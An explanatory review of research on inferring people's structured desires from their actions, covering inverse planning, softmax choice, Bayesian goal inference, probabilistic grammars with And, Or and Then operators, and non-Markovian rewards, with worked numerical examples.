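# Probabilistic grammars over reward functions: inferring temporal and logical structure in human goals

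## Inferring desires from behaviour: the basic ideas

A probabilistic grammar over reward functions formally describes what a person might want when that desire has several parts. For example, at breakfast a person may want tea, or else coffee with milk, and a scone after either. Someone watching her in the kitchen cannot see that desire and has to infer it from what she does, an ability psychologists call theory of mind. *Interpreting actions by attributing compositional desires* (Velez-Ginorio, Siegel and colleagues, 2017) models the observer's guess as a calculation that needs a set of rules for generating the desires a person could have and a model of how someone with a given desire would act to satisfy it.

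The calculation has to separate desires, intentions and actions, which everyday speech mixes together. A desire is what the person wants, written as an expression that she may be able to satisfy in more than one way. An intention is one ordered sequence of subgoals that would satisfy the desire, where a subgoal is a single thing to reach, such as an object or a place. Actions are the movements that carry out the intention. Exactly three intentions would satisfy the breakfast desire: tea and then the scone; coffee, milk and then the scone; or milk, coffee and then the scone. She chooses one and acts on it by walking to the kettle.

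An observer sees only what a person does, and more than one desire can explain it. *Compositional desires as compositional programs* (2021), Velez-Ginorio's master's thesis, describes a man who makes tea, eats a scone and leaves for work. The obvious reading is that he wanted tea and then a scone, but he may have been just as happy with coffee and milk, and made tea because he was late and coffee takes longer. The two desires produce the same behaviour this morning but could produce different behaviour tomorrow, if somebody else has already made the coffee. His behaviour does rule out some desires, such as wanting only coffee or wanting the scone before the tea.

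Velez-Ginorio and colleagues illustrate three properties of desires with a character named Bob, who wants breakfast. First, a desire can be met in several ways. Bob can cook at home, go to the café nearby or go to a coffee shop that is out of his way. Second, a desire can have logical and temporal structure. If Bob cooks, he may have to visit the grocery store before the kitchen, but inside the store he can pick up the coffee and the milk in either order. Third, meeting a desire removes the appeal of the alternatives, so the café and a scone at home attract Bob only until he has eaten. Because desires have structure, meeting only part of one, or doing the parts in the wrong order, may bring no reward. For a person who likes coffee only with milk, coffee alone is worth nothing, and exercising after a bath does not satisfy a wish to exercise and then bathe.

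These observations about familiar wants are not backed by data, but they are hard to dispute. They are a problem for the models before 2017, which mostly tied each desire to a single state of the world that the person either reached or did not.

### From a desire to actions

To predict what someone with a given desire will do, the observer needs a model of planning. The usual one is the Markov decision process (MDP), a model of sequential choice with four parts. Velez-Ginorio explains them with a map divided into squares, where each square is a state and the actions are steps in the compass directions. Transition probabilities give the chance that a step from one square ends in another. On a slippery floor, for example, a step to the right may end in a different square than intended. The reward function assigns a value to states. If the person wants the scone, the scone's square has a positive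 reward and every other square has zero. (Structured desires will require a broader kind of reward function, which may assign a value to a whole course of behaviour.) Solving the MDP means finding, for every square, the action that leads to the highest expected reward.

Squares on a map are the simplest states, but a state can include other information. *Action understanding as inverse planning* (Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum, 2009) gives golf as an example. The state comprises the hole, the score, the stroke number and the position of the ball, and an action is a choice of club and shot. The transition probabilities are more spread out for difficult shots, and every stroke has a cost of 1.

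The planner must also account for the cost of actions. In the mazes that Baker and colleagues used, a step north, south, east or west costs 1 unit and a diagonal step costs √2, in proportion to the distance. Standing still also costs 1. Utility is reward minus cost. If a scone is worth 10 to somebody and the café is four steps away, going there has a utility of 6. If it is twelve steps away, the utility is −2, and she stays where she is. The utility of an intention with several subgoals is the reward for fulfilling the desire minus the summed costs of reaching each subgoal in turn.

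There is evidence that people reason about others in these terms from an early age. *The Naïve Utility Calculus* (Jara-Ettinger, Gweon and colleagues, 2016) reviews an experiment in which five-year-olds watched a puppet choose crackers over cookies when both were equally near, and cookies over crackers when the cookies were closer. The children judged that the puppet preferred crackers, which it had chosen when the distances were equal. If they had simply equated choice with preference, they would have judged that it liked both equally.

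People do not always choose the best option, and a planner that never erred would make a poor model of them: a single wasted step would count as impossible. Softmax choice allows for mistakes. The probability of an intention I is proportional to the exponential of its utility divided by a temperature, τ:

P(I) ∝ exp(U(I) / τ)

Suppose breakfast has a reward of 10, tea and a scone take 4 units of effort, and either order of coffee, milk and scone takes 6. The utilities are then 6, 4 and 4. With τ at 1, the person chooses the tea about 79 per cent of the time. This falls to about 45 per cent when τ is 4 and rises above 99.9 per cent when τ is 0.25. As τ grows without limit, the probability of each of the three intentions approaches one third. Only the differences between utilities matter, so adding the same amount to every reward would not change the probabilities.

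Jara-Ettinger and colleagues justify the noise on the grounds that a person estimates her own costs and rewards inexactly, so she easily confuses two plans of nearly equal utility but seldom confuses two whose utilities differ greatly. The observer applies the same rule twice, first to the choice among intentions and then to the choice of a route. Baker and colleagues use β for the inverse of τ, so a high β corresponds to a low τ. Ruiz-Serra and Harré (2023) write in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning as the Algorithmic Basis for Theory of Mind* that this parameter can represent how rational an observer takes the person to be.

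### From actions back to a desire

Bayes' rule turns the prediction around. The observer starts with a prior, the probability of each desire D before seeing anything. The likelihood is the probability that a person with that desire would have produced the observed actions A. Multiplying the two, and rescaling so that the results sum to one, yields the posterior, the probability of each desire given the actions:

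P(D | A) ∝ P(A | D) P(D)

Velez-Ginorio gives the example of a person who enters a grocery store and may want either groceries or the bathroom. Entering is equally likely under both goals, so only the prior separates them, say 0.9 for groceries and 0.1 for the bathroom. She then walks straight past the shelves to the back of the store, which might have a probability of 0.05 if she wants groceries and 0.9 if she wants the bathroom. Multiplying each prior by its likelihood gives 0.045 and 0.09, so after rescaling the bathroom has a posterior of two thirds. It is now the more probable goal despite its low prior, because it makes her behaviour much more likely.

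Inverse planning applies this rule, using a planner to compute the likelihood. For each candidate desire, the observer runs the planner forwards to find the probability of the observed actions, then weights it by the prior. Baker and colleagues compare this procedure with vision, which researchers sometimes describe as inverse graphics because it recovers a scene from an image, the reverse of what a graphics program does. *Adaptive Social Learning using Theory of Mind* (2025) inverts a planner with softmax choice to infer both a person's goal and her beliefs, whereas the 2017 model assumed that she knew her surroundings.

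The likelihood connects actions to desires only because the observer expects people to act efficiently. Velez-Ginorio and colleagues give the example of a cookie jar. If somebody walks straight towards it, an observer can guess before she arrives that she wants a cookie. If she wanders about before reaching it, the observer may conclude that she found it by chance.

In a corridor, the jar stands four steps ahead and each step costs 1. A step backwards wastes two units, because she must also undo it. With τ at about 0.91, softmax choice therefore gives a step towards the jar a probability of 0.9. A person with no destination goes either way with probability 0.5. After two steps forward, the likelihood is 0.81 if she wants the cookie and 0.25 if she is walking aimlessly, which favours the cookie by about three to one when she is halfway there. If she walks straight to the jar, the ratio is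 more than ten to one by the time she reaches it. But if she takes eight steps forward and four back to reach it, the likelihoods are roughly 0.00004 and 0.00024, which favours aimless walking by nearly six to one.

Infants also appear to expect efficient action. *Teleological origins of mentalistic action explanations* (1998) describes a study in which infants repeatedly watched a small circle jump over a rectangle to approach a large circle, until the event was familiar. After the rectangle was removed, the infants looked longer when the small circle still jumped than when it took a straight path, which they had never seen it take. Longer looking usually indicates that an event has violated an expectation. Gergely and Csibra (2003), in *Teleological reasoning in infancy*, attribute such results to a principle of rational action that relates an action to its end state and the physical constraints.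 They argue that one-year-olds can apply this principle without attributing mental states. Jara-Ettinger and colleagues read the findings as an early form of reasoning about costs and rewards, but concede that experiments have not yet separated a general notion of cost from a simple preference for short or straight paths.

The naïve utility calculus is a theory of how people *think* others decide, so the fact that real people are often inefficient is not an objection to its assumption that agents act efficiently. Jara-Ettinger and colleagues grant that utility theory fails to predict actual behaviour in many economic settings. Evidence that observers do not expect others to act efficiently would count against the assumption.

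A harder problem is that behaviour alone never determines what a person desires. Ruiz-Serra and Harré point out that many reward functions can make the same course of action optimal, and some of these are degenerate. For example, if the reward is zero everywhere and there are no costs, anything a person does is optimal. The inferred desires therefore also depend on the prior and on which desires are considered in the first place.

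### A grammar as a source of candidate desires

Desires can combine without limit. A person can want tea, then a scone, then another scone, and so on, so an observer cannot list every possible desire, as they could if each were for a single object. A context-free grammar can describe an unlimited set of expressions with a finite set of rewriting rules. Each rule replaces one symbol with a string of symbols, and the grammar is called "context-free" because a rule applies to its symbol regardless of the symbols around it.

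Goodman, Tenenbaum and colleagues (2008), in *A Rational Analysis of Rule-based Concept Learning*, explain the idea with a grammar of two rules:

A → Aa
A → b

The process starts with A. The second rule turns A into b, and the process stops because no A remains to rewrite. Using the first rule once and then the second gives ba, while using the first rule twice and then the second gives baa. The grammar generates only strings made of b followed by zero or more a's. If b stands for "tea" and each a for "then a scone", each string describes a breakfast someone might want.

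The grammar becomes probabilistic when each rule has a probability and the probabilities of all the rules for one symbol sum to one. The probability of an expression is the product of the probabilities of the rules that built it (if several derivations lead to the same expression, their products are added). If the first rule has probability 0.4 and the second 0.6, then "tea" has probability 0.6, "tea, then a scone" has 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.24, and adding a second scone gives 0.096. Each further scone multiplies the probability by 0.4, so the probabilities sum to one even though there are infinitely many expressions. The grammar thus supplies a prior for every desire, without anyone having to assign each one by hand. It is a simplicity prior because the probability falls as the expression gets longer.

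Rules that replace one rewritable symbol with two need more care. If A → AA had a probability above one half and A → b had the rest, some derivations would grow forever, and the probabilities of the finished expressions would sum to less than one. This matters for desires because "this and that" has two parts, either of which may itself be complex. Instead of the toy rules, the 2017 grammar uses the operators And, Or and Then, which combine parts in this way.

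*Cognitive science as a source of forward and inverse models* (2021) likens reading a mind to parsing a sentence, where both the kinds of words and the ways they combine constrain the parse. It also notes that most models of the observer define utility over the states of an MDP, which amounts to having words without much grammar. A grammar over reward functions adds the missing rules of combination. Each expression it generates determines what earns reward, and inverse planning compares whole expressions instead of single destinations. Evidence that such a grammar can describe the desires people attribute to one another would be convincing only if the model's posteriors tracked human judgments across many behaviours, and did so better than models without the grammar or without the planner. The evidence would also have to show that the structure people perceive belongs to the desire, and not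 to the plan that serves it or to the way the world works.

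## Before 2017: goals as destinations, concepts as rules built by a grammar

The 2017 grammar of desires combined two separate lines of research. Inverse planning models could infer a person's goal from her movements, but only if the goal was simple, such as reaching a place. Concept learning models used a grammar to build complicated rules from simple parts, but these were rules for classifying objects, not behaviour.

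### Goals as destinations

Baker and colleagues begin their 2009 paper with a woman who is walking down the street when she stops, turns and runs the other way. She may be heading for one place by an erratic route, she may have changed her mind about where to go, or she may have finished an errand, such as posting a letter, and set off for her next destination. The researchers built a model of each explanation, all using the same softmax planner.

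In the fixed-goal model, the person pursues a single destination until she reaches it, so any detour counts as noise. In the changing-goal model, she switches destination after each step with probability γ. In the subgoal model, she passes through one other place on the way with probability κ. Either of these last two models reduces to the fixed-goal model when its probability is zero. For comparison, the researchers added a last-movement rule, which takes the goal to be the object the person has just moved towards. This rule is the changing-goal model with γ set to 1, so earlier steps don't matter.

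Sixteen people watched animations of a dot crossing a grid 17 squares wide and 9 high. The instructions described each dot as an alien heading for a goal. Goals A and B were in the upper and lower right corners, and goal C's location varied. A wall rose from the bottom edge, sometimes with a gap in it. Each animation paused before the alien arrived, and participants rated how likely each goal was. In a second experiment, 16 people saw a longer stretch of the path and judged which goal the alien had in mind at an earlier point. In a third, 23 people saw complete paths and predicted how the same alien would travel from a new starting place.

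The table gives the correlation between each model's predictions and people's average judgments, calculated with a method that guards against overfitting. A value of 1 would be a perfect match.

| Model | Current goal | Earlier goal | Path from a new start |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed goal | 0.82 | 0.57 | −0.03 |
| Changing goal | 0.97 | 0.95 | 0.54 |
| Subgoal | 0.93 | 0.58 | 0.96 |
| Last movement | 0.96 | 0.91 | 0.54 |

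In the first experiment, people judged A and B about equally likely when the alien walked around a solid wall. When it took the same route around a wall with a gap, they rated B lower, because an alien going to B could have cut through the gap. The planner reproduces this without any special rule about gaps, because it assigns a lower probability to the long route to B when a shorter one is available.

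The last-movement rule scored almost as well as the changing-goal model because the two make similar predictions for most paths. In the few informative trials, the latest steps fitted A and B equally well but the earlier route favoured A. People rated A nearly twice as likely as B in these trials, while the last-movement rule gave them about equal ratings. This is better evidence that people take the whole path into account than the difference between scores of 0.96 and 0.97.

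The fixed-goal and subgoal models did badly in the second experiment because both assume one final destination. They had to produce the same answer for every point on a path, but people's answers varied from point to point.

Any path can be explained by inventing enough subgoals, so the third experiment tested when a detour leads people to infer one. Baker and colleagues describe a person whose route home from work sometimes bends. A single bend may mean nothing. But if she passes the same spot on her way home from the doctor's, and has to go well out of her way to do so, she probably has a reason to go there. Participants saw up to four paths by one alien, then chose between a direct path from a new starting place and an indirect one through the possible subgoal.

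Bayes' rule makes the same trade-off. Suppose κ is 0.6, spread evenly over the 136 squares of the grid in this experiment. Each square then has a prior probability of about 0.004 of being the subgoal, and the prior probability of no subgoal is 0.4. The observed paths must be about 90 times as likely with a particular subgoal as without it for the two explanations to be equally probable. One detour that favours the subgoal by ten to one is not enough, but a second such detour through the same square, from a different start, brings the ratio to a hundred to one. People likewise inferred subgoals more strongly from longer detours and as examples accumulated. The fixed-goal model always predicted the direct path. The changing-goal model, which the researchers had to extend for this task, treated each detour as a change of mind and predicted more of them.

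No single model was closest to people's judgments in all three experiments. Baker and colleagues suggest that people choose the kind of goal that best explains what they have seen. They calculated how probable all the paths in each experiment were, taken together, under each model. In every experiment, the model that made the paths most probable was also the closest to people's judgments. This explanation is reasonable, but they proposed it after seeing the results, and it rests on three experiments whose questions also differed.

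Goals in the subgoal model already have a little temporal structure, in the form "first this place, then that one", but the researchers built that form in by hand. The model allows at most one subgoal, which always comes before the destination, and it cannot represent a goal whose order doesn't matter. Suppose somebody wants coffee and milk, and on Monday fetches the coffee first because it is nearer. The model can represent this only as wanting to pass the coffee on the way to the milk. If she starts beside the milk on Tuesday, it predicts that she will walk past the milk to the coffee and then come back.

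### Desires as a value for each option

The aliens could see everything in the mazes, so the models didn't need to represent what an agent believed. *Rational quantitative attribution of beliefs, desires and percepts in human mentalizing* (Baker, Jara-Ettinger and colleagues, 2017) models beliefs as well. In its main example, a student leaves his office to buy lunch. Three food trucks, Korean, Lebanese and Mexican, share two parking spots, so at least one truck is always missing. He can see the Korean truck in the near spot, but a building hides the far one. He walks past the Korean truck, looks round the building, sees the Lebanese truck, and goes back to the Korean one. Observers conclude that he likes Mexican food best and expected to find the Mexican truck, although it never appears in the scene.

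The model replaces the MDP with a partially observable one, in which the agent sees only part of the state. The student starts with probabilities for what is behind the building, revises them when he sees the far spot, and plans using his current beliefs. The observer considers combinations of initial beliefs and desires, because neither can be worked out alone.

If the Korean truck is worth 6 to the student and is 2 steps away, and each step subtracts 1, going there gives a utility of 4. The far spot is 6 steps away, and returning from there to the Korean truck takes another 4, so if he looks and has to come back, his utility is 6 − 10 = −4. If Mexican food is worth 12 to him, finding that truck at the far spot gives a utility of 6, and looking is the better choice only if he is more than 80 per cent sure that it is there. If Mexican food is worth 22, he needs to be only a little over 40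 per cent sure. His walk past the Korean truck is therefore evidence of a strong desire for Mexican food, a confident belief that the truck is there, or some of each.

The researchers analysed ratings from 16 people, who watched such scenes and judged how much the agent liked each truck and what he had first believed about the far spot. Over 73 scenes, the model's correlation with their judgments was 0.91 for desires and 0.78 for beliefs. The correlations were 0.72 and −0.02 for a version in which the agent always knew where the trucks were, and 0.75 and 0.10 for a version with no penalty for walking. A rule based on the direction of movement, with ten fitted weights, did worse than the full model on desires (0.62) but about as well on beliefs (0.77).

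The figure of 0.91 is weaker evidence for the model than it looks. The 73 scenes fall into seven types, such as going straight to the near truck or checking the far spot and returning. Judgments of desire hardly varied within a type, and once Baker and colleagues controlled for type, the model's predictions for individual scenes had almost no correlation with those judgments (0.07). The model therefore correctly predicted how desire judgments differed between the seven types. Belief judgments did vary within types, and a modest correlation of 0.28 remained for them.

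In a second experiment, participants knew which of three food carts the agent preferred and had to infer from his path where the carts were. Over 19 paths and 176 participants, the full model's correlation was 0.91, while none of the three alternatives exceeded 0.63. This is stronger evidence for the planner and the treatment of beliefs, but it did not test the inference of desires, because participants already knew the agent's preferences.

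The food-truck model represents a desire as a list with one number for each truck. Such a list can represent a preference with a fallback, which is a simple kind of "or", as when the student wants Mexican food but will settle for Korean. It cannot represent a desire whose parts depend on one another, such as wanting coffee only with milk, because no single number for coffee would be right. It also cannot represent wanting dessert after lunch but not before. The subgoal model of 2009 can represent a sequence but not alternatives, and neither model can combine small desires into larger ones.

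In the model, the student walks round the building because looking may lead to a better lunch. He has no separate desire for information, so "first find out what is there" is not a subgoal, though it may look like one. This shows that people can do things in a particular order even if their goals don't specify one.

### Concepts as rules

Research on concepts already had a way of combining parts. Goodman and colleagues treat a concept as a rule that decides whether an object belongs to a category. The learner sees a few labelled objects and has to infer the rule. Their grammar writes each rule like a dictionary entry with one or more senses, where each sense is a list of required features. In simplified form:

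D → C or D
D → False
C → P and C
C → True

D stands for the definition, C for one sense of it, and P for a statement about one feature, such as "feature 1 is 0". "True" and "False" only end a list. To build the rule "feature 1 is 0", the grammar turns D into "C or D" and the remaining D into "False". It then turns C into "P and C", the remaining C into "True", and P into "feature 1 is 0". Using the first and third lines more often gives longer rules.

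Goodman and colleagues averaged over all possible probabilities for each line of the grammar instead of choosing one, and short rules still had higher priors. One classic set of examples has nine objects, each with four two-valued features. Five of the objects belong to the category. The rule "feature 1 is 0" classifies seven of the nine correctly. A longer rule, "features 1 and 3 are both 0, or features 2 and 4 are both 0", classifies all nine correctly, but its prior is tens of thousands of times lower.

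The likelihood determines whether the longer rule's extra accuracy outweighs its lower prior probability. Each object that a rule misclassifies multiplies its likelihood by e⁻ᵇ, where b measures how reluctant the learner is to treat an example as an outlier. With b at 1, the short rule's two errors reduce its likelihood by a factor of about 7, far too little to offset its advantage in the prior. With b at 6, they reduce it by a factor of about 160,000, and the longer rule becomes more probable. Seeing the whole set several times has the same effect as raising b, so the model predicts that people start with simple rules and move to more complicated ones as training continues.

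Definite rules can still produce graded judgments, because the learner is unsure which rule is correct. After training on the nine objects, people put an object they had not seen, with all four features at 0, into the category 82 per cent of the time. The model predicts 95 per cent, because the object belongs to the category under nearly all the probable rules.

Many experiments on concepts had used a few hand-picked categories, which may happen to suit one theory. To avoid this, Goodman and colleagues drew their examples at random. They showed 47 students pictures of amoeba-like creatures with seven two-valued features, such as a solid or fuzzy boundary and one or two nuclei. For each new species, a student studied three to six members and two non-members for 15 to 30 seconds, then classified all 128 possible creatures without feedback. The experiment produced 140 runs.

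With its parameters fixed in advance, the model gave the students' answers an average probability (geometric mean) of about 0.66, compared with 0.5 for guessing. The researchers then fitted two parameters to each run and grouped the answers by the model's predicted probability of a "yes". The predictions explained 97 per cent of the variation between groups in how often students said yes. The model's probabilities were therefore well calibrated, but the 0.66 is a better measure of how well it predicted individual answers. Most students seemed to use rules with only one or two features.

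A grammar of this kind could describe desires if subgoals replaced features. "Coffee and milk, or tea" has the same form as a definition with two senses. But the grammar would still lack a word for "then", because an object has all its features at once. The 2017 grammar adds "then" to "and" and "or". Explaining behaviour also requires considering how much effort it took, whereas a concept learner only checks whether an object satisfies a rule. If a man crosses town for tea when there is coffee beside him, the tea would satisfy a desire for tea or coffee, but he probably did not have that desire.

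### Grammars of actions and grammars of rewards

Researchers in plan recognition, the branch of artificial intelligence that infers an agent's plan from part of its behaviour, had also used grammars, but theirs generated actions. Pynadath and Wellman (2013), in *Probabilistic State-Dependent Grammars for Plan Recognition*, describe drivers on a three-lane road. The symbol for driving can become "pass, then drive", and passing can become "move left, then move right". An observer who sees a car move left works back to the plans that might have produced it.

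An ordinary probabilistic grammar gives each rule a fixed probability. Pynadath and Wellman make the probability depend on the current state, which includes the positions of other cars and the driver's preferred speed, intended exit and aggressiveness. Passing becomes unlikely when the car in front is going faster than the driver wants to go, or when the driver's exit is near. Their full traffic grammar has 40 rules, 7 actions and 15 features of the state. An ordinary grammar could achieve the same effect with separate symbols for every combination of starting and ending state, but even with only ten states and rules of at most two symbols, it could be a thousand times as large.

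A grammar over reward functions generates what the person wants and leaves the actions to a planner. Suppose that tea is four steps north of a woman's chair. A simple action grammar has a rule that turns "get tea" into four steps north. If a wall then blocks the direct path, she steps east, walks four steps north and steps back west. The action grammar gives this path a probability of zero, so an observer using it cannot recognise that she is getting tea. With a grammar over reward functions, her desire is still "tea" and the planner finds the six-step route, so the observer can still recognise what she wants.

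A state-dependent grammar can also cope if it has a rule for the detour and gives that rule a high probability when the wall is there. But someone has to supply the rule and its probability, and supply others when the wall moves again. Baker and colleagues similarly criticise earlier probabilistic models, which either took the probabilities of actions as given or estimated them from large sets of observed behaviour. A planner calculates these probabilities from the layout and the reward, so it can make predictions for a new room. The results with the gap in the wall suggest that people can do this too, since they drew different conclusions from the same steps when the wall was different.

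Action grammars have advantages too. Pynadath and Wellman wanted answers within seconds, while the car was still moving, and planning afresh for every possible desire can be slow. Their rules can also describe behaviour that an efficient planner would rarely produce. For example, they allow some probability that a driver will start to pass when he is already at his exit, because he may not have noticed it. But Pynadath and Wellman could not keep track of arbitrary utility functions with a reasonable amount of computation, and they recommend using a finite set of goals or types of driver instead.

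Their rules also put the parts of a plan in a fixed order. When the parts can come in any order, the grammar needs a separate rule for each order: two for coffee and milk, and 120 for five items. A grammar of rewards can cover all 120 with one expression that joins the five items by "and", but the planner still has to evaluate each order.

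## The 2017 grammar of desires and the rewards it defines

Velez-Ginorio and colleagues build every desire from simple goals, such as reaching a place or an object, and three operators, which they call primitives. And joins two desires that must both be met, in either order. Or joins two desires when meeting one is enough. Then joins two desires that must be met in the order given. For a kitchen with four things in it, the rules of the grammar are:

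D → And(D, D)
D → Or(D, D)
D → Then(D, D)
D → Tea, Coffee, Milk or Scone

D stands for any desire. Because D also appears on the right of the first three rules, each part of a desire can be a desire of any size. The breakfast desire (tea, or else coffee with milk, and a scone after either) takes seven steps to build:

1. Then(D, D)
2. Then(Or(D, D), D)
3. Then(Or(Tea, D), D)
4. Then(Or(Tea, And(D, D)), D)
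5. Then(Or(Tea, And(Coffee, D)), D)
6. Then(Or(Tea, And(Coffee, Milk)), D)
7. Then(Or(Tea, And(Coffee, Milk)), Scone)

Three intentions satisfy this desire. Two sequences satisfy And(Coffee, Milk): coffee then milk, or milk then coffee. The Or adds tea as a third option, and the Then puts the scone at the end of each.

Moving the brackets changes the desire. Or(Tea, Then(And(Coffee, Milk), Scone)) has the same operators and objects, but it requires the scone only after coffee and milk. A woman who drinks her tea and leaves has satisfied this second desire but not the first. The English phrase "tea or coffee and milk and then a scone" could describe either.

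The grammar generates many possible desires even for a small world. With three places, it produces 3 expressions with no operator, 27 with one, 486 with two and 10,935 with three. Some are duplicates, such as And(A, B) and And(B, A), and some are pointless, such as Or(A, A).

### Why the reward depends on history

In a standard MDP, the reward is Markovian, meaning that it depends only on the present state, or on the present state and action. A reward that depends on what happened earlier is history-dependent, or non-Markovian. In *Rewarding Behaviors* (1996), Bacchus, Boutilier and Grove give the example of an agent rewarded for delivering coffee only if somebody has asked for it. The agent can deliver coffee with or without a request, so the reward has to depend on whether somebody asked earlier.

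"A then C" has the same problem. Suppose the state is just the square a person is standing on. Reaching C should be rewarded only if she has already been to A, but a reward that depends only on her current square gives C the same value either way, so no such reward can express this desire.

Dividing the reward between the two squares doesn't distinguish the right order from the wrong one. Suppose reaching A gives a reward of *a*, reaching C gives *c*, and rewards add up. Then going to C and then A gives *a* + *c*, the same total as the correct order, A and then C.

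The rewards for And and Or also have to depend on the history of what a person has fetched. For And(Coffee, Milk), fetching only coffee or only milk should earn nothing. If each square had a fixed reward, both rewards would have to be zero, so fetching both would also earn nothing. For Or(Tea, Coffee), either drink alone should earn the full reward, say 10. With fixed rewards, a person who fetched both would earn 20, even though the first drink had already satisfied her.

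The planner runs into the same difficulty. Suppose A is one step to a woman's left and C is one step to her right. To reach A and then C, she has to step left from her starting square, return to it, and then step right. But if the MDP's state is only her location, its solution gives one best action for each square, so it can't include both the left and right steps from her starting square.

Rewards on places can still produce the right behaviour by luck. If A lies on the only route to C, she will pass through both in the right order even if only C is rewarded. But with that reward, she has no reason to visit A once somebody moves it off the route.

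Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021), in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, prove a more general result about reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns to earn more reward. For some combinations of task and environment, no Markovian reward makes all the acceptable ways of behaving optimal and all the others worse. In one example with two states and two actions, the task is to take each action in exactly one state.

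An everyday version is a man who passes through two rooms each morning and wants coffee in exactly one of them, no matter which. For the two rooms to be equally good, drinking coffee must have the same net value in both. If that value is positive, two coffees are best; if it is negative, none is best; and if it is zero, the number makes no difference. Having exactly one coffee is therefore never the single best choice.

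Abel and colleagues also drew tasks at random for small environments, mostly with four states and three actions. In nearly every setting they tried, a Markovian reward could express some of the tasks but not all. Inexpressible tasks are therefore not confined to a few contrived cases. However, the sampled tasks were arbitrary sets of acceptable behaviours, so the result does not indicate how often Markovian rewards fail to express human desires.

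They also prove that a task can have a suitable reward in each of two environments even when no single reward works in both. This matters for desires because a person's desire for breakfast should not have to change when somebody rearranges the kitchen.

### Two ways to plan

Whether a reward is Markovian depends on what the state includes. One remedy for a reward that depends on history is to add a record of progress to the state. In the example with A on the left and C on the right, there are three squares and two possible records, "has been to A" and "has not been to A", giving six states. On the starting square, the best action is now to step left if she has not been to A and right if she has. Reaching C earns a reward only if the record shows that she has been to A. The reward is Markovian again, so standard planning methods work.

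Choosing what to record can be difficult. Bacchus and colleagues give an algorithm that makes this choice automatically for rewards written as statements about the past. It works backwards from each statement to find what must have been true one step earlier, and so what the planner has to remember.

In one of their examples, the world has two facts, P and Q, each true or false, so there are four states. The agent earns a reward if Q is true now and P was true two steps ago. In the two states where Q is false, there is no reward now, but the planner must store whether P was true one step ago because the next reward may depend on it. This gives four expanded states. In the two states where Q is true, the planner must also store whether P was true two steps ago, which gives eight more. The planner therefore needs 12 states instead of 4.

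Recording only what is relevant to the reward can greatly reduce how much a planner has to track. If the reward depends only on whether the agent has ever reached a goal, a single yes-or-no record is enough, however long the history. But some rewards require much larger records. To fetch five objects in a fixed order, a planner has to track only how many it has, from none to five, which gives six possible records. If any order will do, it has to track which ones it has, which gives 32.

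The other remedy, which the 2017 model uses, is to expand the desire into its intentions and plan each leg of the journey separately. Each leg has one destination, so a reward on one square is enough. In his 2021 thesis, Velez-Ginorio explains that *n* objects need only *n* MDPs, one for each. Solving the MDP for milk gives the best route to the milk from every square. For the intention coffee, milk, scone, the model joins the routes from the person's chair to the coffee, from the coffee to the milk, and from the milk to the scone. The history is in the list of subgoals, so the planner for each leg does not have to track it.

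This method is simple when there are few subgoals, but the number of intentions can grow faster than the number of records. Five objects in any order give 120 intentions and 32 records, while ten give more than 3.6 million intentions and 1,024 records. Velez-Ginorio and colleagues used only three locations in their experiment, where three subgoals in any order give six intentions.

The two methods can also predict different behaviour. Suppose a woman wants tea or coffee and sets off for the tea, but the floor is slippery and she slides most of the way to the coffee. If her state includes a record of progress, she plans again from where she is and will probably take the coffee. In the 2017 model, she commits to the tea before setting off, so she walks back to it. People surely switch in such cases, though the difference would seldom matter in a small map where every step succeeds.

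### One reward for the whole desire

Even a desire for a single object doesn't specify how often the agent receives the reward. Bacchus and colleagues distinguish several possibilities. Rewarding the agent at every moment the goal holds encourages it to keep the goal true, while rewarding it only at the first such moment encourages it to achieve the goal once. The agent could also receive the reward periodically, at most once in a given number of steps.

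In the 2017 model, a person earns one reward, R, for fulfilling the whole desire and nothing for the separate parts. The utility of an intention is therefore:

U(I) = R − (c₁ + c₂ + … + cₙ)

Here c₁ is the cost of getting from the starting place to the first subgoal, c₂ is the cost of getting from the first subgoal to the second, and so on. In the earlier breakfast example, a reward of 10 and a cost of 2 for each leg give a utility of 6 for tea and a scone, and 4 for coffee, milk and a scone.

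Rewarding each subgoal instead would reverse the result. With a reward of 10 for each item, tea and a scone would have a utility of 20 − 4 = 16, while coffee, milk and a scone would have 30 − 6 = 24. The person would then prefer the coffee only because it involves more stops.

Because every intention of a desire earns the same reward, the reward has no effect on which one she chooses. Softmax choice gives intention I, with total cost C(I), the probability

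P(I | D) = exp((R − C(I)) / τ) / Σ exp((R − C(J)) / τ)

where the sum runs over all the intentions J that satisfy the desire D. Each term contains the factor exp(R / τ), so it cancels:

P(I | D) = exp(−C(I) / τ) / Σ exp(−C(J) / τ)

With τ at 1, the person chooses tea and a scone about 79 per cent of the time, whether the reward for breakfast is 0, 10 or 1,000. The reward also cancels out when the person chooses a route, because every route that completes an intention earns the same reward. Velez-Ginorio notes that if the rewards are equal, the person tends to choose the intention with the lower cost.

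The model therefore cannot estimate how much somebody wants something. If someone climbs a mountain for a scone, an observer would normally conclude that she wants the scone a great deal. The model would support this inference if it included the option of staying at home. Staying would have a utility of zero and going would have a utility of R − C, the reward minus the cost, so going would be evidence that R is large. But the model's intentions include only sequences that satisfy the desire, which excludes staying at home.

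The model also cannot represent a preference between two ways of satisfying a desire. Suppose tea is 2 steps away and coffee is 8, and a man walks to the coffee. If he wanted tea or coffee, the model gives this choice a probability of only about 0.25 per cent with τ at 1, so an observer using the model will conclude that he wanted coffee and not tea. But he might be willing to accept tea and like coffee much more. If coffee is worth 20 to him and tea 10, the utilities after subtracting the steps are 12 and 8, and he chooses coffee about 98 per cent of the time.

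If the coffee had run out the next day, a man who prefers coffee but will accept tea would have tea, while a man who wants only coffee would not. The food-truck model can represent such a fallback. The 2017 grammar adds structure to that model but loses these degrees of preference. Giving each side of an Or its own reward would restore some of them, but the observer would then have to infer the reward values as well as the structure.

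### The same idea as a programming language

Velez-Ginorio and colleagues explain in words how a desire becomes a set of intentions. In his thesis, Velez-Ginorio gives exact rules for this step by restating the model as a small programming language called Act. An Act program is a desire, and running it produces actions. He bases Act on the lambda calculus, a family of minimal languages that computer scientists use to study programs, partly so that other researchers can reproduce the model exactly.

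Act's syntax, the rules for what counts as a valid program, allows three basic kinds of desire: an object, a choice written (Or d₁ d₂), and an order written (Then d₁ d₂). Either part of a choice or an order can be any desire. The semantics, the rules for what happens when a program runs, first turn each desire into a list of intentions:

- An object becomes a list with one intention, which contains only that object.
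- Or puts the intentions from both sides into one list.
- Then joins every intention on the left to every intention on the right, with the left one first.

Two further rules let us evaluate the parts of an expression before the whole. A final rule passes an intention to an MDP, which produces the actions. This rule makes Act a probabilistic language, because the same desire can lead to different actions on different runs.

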